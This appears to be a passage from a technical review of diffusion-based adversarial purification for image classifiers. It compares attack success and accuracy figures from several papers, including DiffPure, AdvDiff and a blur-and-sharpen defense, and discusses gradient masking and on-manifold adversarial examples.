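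An attacker usually doesn't know which noise the purifier will draw, so the standard approach is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the attack's gradient over many draws. Liu and Wei also tested an attacker who knows the noise, by using the same random numbers for the attack and the test. The table gives accuracy with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Attacker | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
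|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Noise unknown | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Noise unknown, with EOT | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Noise known | 23.7% | 29.5% |

If the defender can keep the noise secret, some of the gap between the rows is real protection, of the kind expected from the neighbor argument. An attacker who knows the noise needs an input whose one replacement fools the classifier, while an attacker who doesn't know it has to make many possible replacements fool the classifier at once, which is harder even with perfect gradients. With secret noise, Liu and Wei therefore go too far in attributing most of the apparent robustness to gradient masking caused by the randomness and counting only the accuracy in the last row as genuine.

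How much of it is real is uncertain, because EOT may be far from the best attack on unknown noise. Liu and Wei found that perturbations from EOT had a correlation of only 0.17 with those designed for the actual noise, but that perturbations designed for two different draws of the noise had a correlation of only 0.08 with each other. If that is typical of all pairs, the best single perturbation would have a correlation of √0.08, or about 0.29, with each of them. EOT's 0.17 is lower, so a better attack could probably reduce the 59.3%, but no attack on unknown noise could match all the draws closely.

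*Purify++* (2023) treats randomness as a useful part of purification. If both the noising and the denoising follow a deterministic equation, the purifier returns the input exactly, with the adversarial perturbation still in it. Random noise therefore has a function besides hiding the gradient. Adding it to the noising stage, while keeping the denoising deterministic, improved robustness.

Denoising also gives some protection when the attacker knows the noise. As Liu and Wei raised the number of noising steps from 10 to 100 and then 150, accuracy against this attacker rose from 0.1% to 23.7% and then 35.3%. Over the same range, the purifier reduced small random perturbations to 55%, 23% and 20% of their original length. From this shrinkage and the classifier's sensitivity, Liu and Wei predicted an accuracy of 26.0% at 100 steps, close to the measured 23.7%. Random perturbations are almost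 entirely off the manifold, so this part of the robustness seems to come from moving inputs back toward it, while the rest comes from keeping the noise secret.

Diffusion purifiers, like Defense-GAN, have been hard to evaluate. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), general-purpose attacks failed against them because of vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and *ADBM* (2024) both proposed more reliable tests. Liu and Wei report that under such tests, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the original 70.6% to about 46%.

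In 2025, Dai, Wang and colleagues listed accuracies from 46.8% to 73.2% for earlier diffusion purifiers at that budget under an attack with EOT. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues designed perturbations against one diffusion purifier and tested them on eight other purifiers, where they succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at a budget of 4/255. These results don't by themselves demonstrate on-manifold adversarial examples, because the attacks could change the pixels in any direction and the purifier may have failed to remove the change. The attacks by Wang, Zheng and colleagues also worked against blurring and image compression, which use no learned manifold.

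### Tests with generated adversarial images

Unrestricted adversarial examples are a more direct test, because the attacker can make a whole image instead of adding a perturbation to one. In *AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) sent several kinds of adversarial images through DiffPure to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel attacks, to perturb diffusion-generated images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They also tested their own version of AdvDiffuser and a photo-editing attack that is also called DiffAttack.

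| Attack | Success without a defense | Success behind DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 95.1% | 22.2% |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 28.9% |
| DiffAttack (photo editing) | 92.8% | 30.6% |
| Search of a GAN's latent space (BigGAN) | 96.8% | 40.1% |
| AdvDiff, chosen wrong class | 99.8% | 41.6% |
| AdvDiff, any wrong class | 99.5% | 75.2% |

AdvDiff takes its gradients from the classifier alone, so its images fooled the defended system without being designed to. The table therefore doesn't measure how well DiffPure resists an attacker who knows about the defense. The 22.2% for AutoAttack in particular makes DiffPure look stronger than it is, because pixel attacks that ignore a defense can be very fragile. Dai, Wang and colleagues found that the classifier got 38% of AutoAttack images right after their pixel values were merely converted to whole numbers, and a simple blur raised this to 56%.

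Among attacks that did not account for the purifier, the best version of AdvDiff succeeded more than three times as often as AutoAttack. Either its errors must extend over larger regions, or it must change images in a way that denoising preserves. Using a diffusion model to make the image is not enough to produce this advantage, since AdvDiffuser did only slightly better than AutoAttack.

When AdvDiff aimed at a chosen class, DiffPure made the attack fail on more than half of the images. This is consistent with Collins and colleagues' view that AdvDiff's guidance often adds only a small perturbation to an otherwise normal image. Images from the version that accepted any wrong class survived DiffPure much more often, but they were less realistic, with a Fréchet inception distance of 22.8 compared with 16.2 for the targeted version. Some may no longer have clearly belonged to their intended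 class.

Dai, Wang and colleagues later tested four diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, and their own defense. Theirs blurs the image slightly, then restores the detail with a diffusion model trained to sharpen low-resolution images. The table gives classification accuracy after purification.

| Dataset and attack | Four diffusion purifiers, no attack | Four diffusion purifiers, under attack | Blur and sharpen, no attack | Blur and sharpen, under attack |
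|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AdvDiff | 95–96% | 22–27% | 96.8% | 34.0% |
| ImageNet, AdvDiff | 91–93% | 25–27% | 97.8% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, DiffAttack (photo editing) | 67–71% | 59–62% | 75.3% | 65.5% |

For AdvDiff on ImageNet, the unattacked images also came from a diffusion model. With purification, the classifiers got more than 90% of those right, so the low accuracy under attack isn't simply a result of using generated images. The photo-editing attack lowered accuracy by only 7 to 9 points with the four purifiers. Dai, Wang and colleagues point out that this attack starts from real photographs and so resembles an ordinary perturbation attack, which these defenses were built to stop.

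The two papers are not fully independent evidence. They share a lead author, and the later paper reports 24.8% accuracy for DiffPure on ImageNet, which is exactly 100% minus the 75.2% attack success rate in the earlier one. The later paper probably repeats the test in which any wrong class counted as a success for AdvDiff.

One of the four purifiers, MimicDiffusion, starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only to guide the denoising. Its accuracy against AdvDiff on ImageNet was 25.4%, no better than DiffPure's. This is some evidence that the errors don't come from a leftover pixel perturbation, although the guidance could reintroduce one.

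Dai, Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that AdvDiff makes its images with the same kind of diffusion model that purifies them. An image that such a model can produce already fits what the purifier has learned, so purification should change its content little. This resembles the on-manifold problem of earlier defenses, if the manifold is taken to be the one the model learned. The explanation also fits the better results of the blur-and-sharpen defense, which uses a different model. But that defense also differs from the others by blurring, and the tests on these images don't separate the effects of the two differences.

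The blurring step also blocks gradients, which Dai, Wang and colleagues present as an advantage. But blocked gradients make their accuracy of about 81% against small perturbations on CIFAR-10 unconvincing, for the reasons Athalye and colleagues gave for earlier defenses. They can't explain the improvement against AdvDiff in the same way, because AdvDiff doesn't use the purifier's gradients.

Under the neighbor argument, the ImageNet figure of 75.2% is the share of misclassified neighbors, averaged over images. If no more than half of the neighbors were misclassified for most of the images, the average would be below 75%. So for at least half of the images, the classifier was wrong on more than half of the replacements DiffPure could have returned, and a majority vote over many runs would not have corrected the error.

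So errors large enough to survive the noise exist around images from a diffusion model, provided that the images kept their intended class. This doesn't establish that the replacement images are realistic enough to count as points on the data manifold. People would have to label the purified images and judge whether they look real to distinguish a classifier's error on real data from an error on generated images that differ from real data.
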